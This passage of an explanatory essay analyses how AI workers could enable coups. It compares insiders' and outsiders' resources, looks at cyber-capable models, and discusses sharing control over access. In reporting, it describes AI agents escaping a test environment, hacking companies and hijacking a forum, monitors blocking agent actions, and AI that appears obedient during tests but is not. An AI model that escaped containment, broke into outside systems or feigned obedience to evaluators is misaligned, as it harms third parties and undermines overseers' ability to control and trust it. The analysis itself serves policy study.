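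In any case, current models would be unreliable in a conspiracy. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German coding forum, after an earlier group had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's models have also broken into outside organisations during tests. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or at least 21,000. Some were probably false alarms, but a plot that relied on thousands of agents could fail because one of them did something conspicuous.

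Davidson and colleagues agree that obviously disobedient AI would deter most plotters. They worry more about AI that seems obedient during tests but is not. A leader might use it to seize power and then lose that power to the AI, in which case the model's unreliability would not have protected anyone.

### Insiders and outsiders

People who could misuse AI workers start with very different resources. Insiders are people with authority over a large data centre, such as a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company. Outsiders have only downloaded models and whatever chips they can buy or rent. The table assumes that insiders have 10,000 chips and outsiders have 64, with each chip running 20 workers.

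| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers at once | 200,000 | 1,280 |
| Best model available | The newest, perhaps without restrictions | Open-weight, about four to seven months behind |
| What they lack | Staff who will cooperate or fail to notice | Computing power, official data and command of any armed force |

The outsiders' 1,280 AI workers would cost about $1.1 million a year in chip rental, but they couldn't search a police database without access to it, and soldiers wouldn't take orders from them. Outsiders could use AI to write propaganda, make plans or attack badly defended computers, but they would still have to recruit fighters and buy weapons. If their agents failed at a task, they would also have fewer experts to notice the failure and fewer spare chips to try again.

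Insiders lack different things depending on their job. A chief executive may control the models and chips but no soldiers, while a president commands the army but needs a company's engineers to adapt that company's AI, at least while those engineers are hard to replace. The two working together would be much more dangerous than either alone. Davidson and colleagues therefore oppose putting all advanced AI development into one government project unless other risks make it necessary, and they want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers.

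How long insiders have exclusive use of a model also matters. Open-weight models now catch up in several months, which leaves little time to turn a better model into lasting power. But if AI research sped up tenfold, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now. Davidson and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to grow in this way once AI can do most AI research. Judging by their own figures, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have reached that point.

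### The cyber models of 2026

A coup by hacking was a distant possibility when Davidson and colleagues published their argument. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made part of it more immediate in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. A small group might now be able to disrupt a government at a critical moment without a large team of skilled hackers.

Disruption falls well short of a coup, because an attacker who shut down a ministry's computers for a day would still need armed people to take advantage of the confusion. Davidson and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over many autonomous weapons at once, but no army yet relies on such weapons widely enough to make that possible.

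Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to some customers and to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that includes Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. A year earlier, Davidson and colleagues had made a similar proposal, to give powerful cyber models first to the people who secure critical systems.

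Restricting a model in this way keeps it from outsiders but increases the advantage of the insiders who have it. Much of the debate about AI and coups has therefore turned to who gets access and who decides. A private company chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences first. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing that control among auditors, legislators and several parts of government, who could monitor how the model is used. More people could then misuse or leak it, but no single person could use it in secret.
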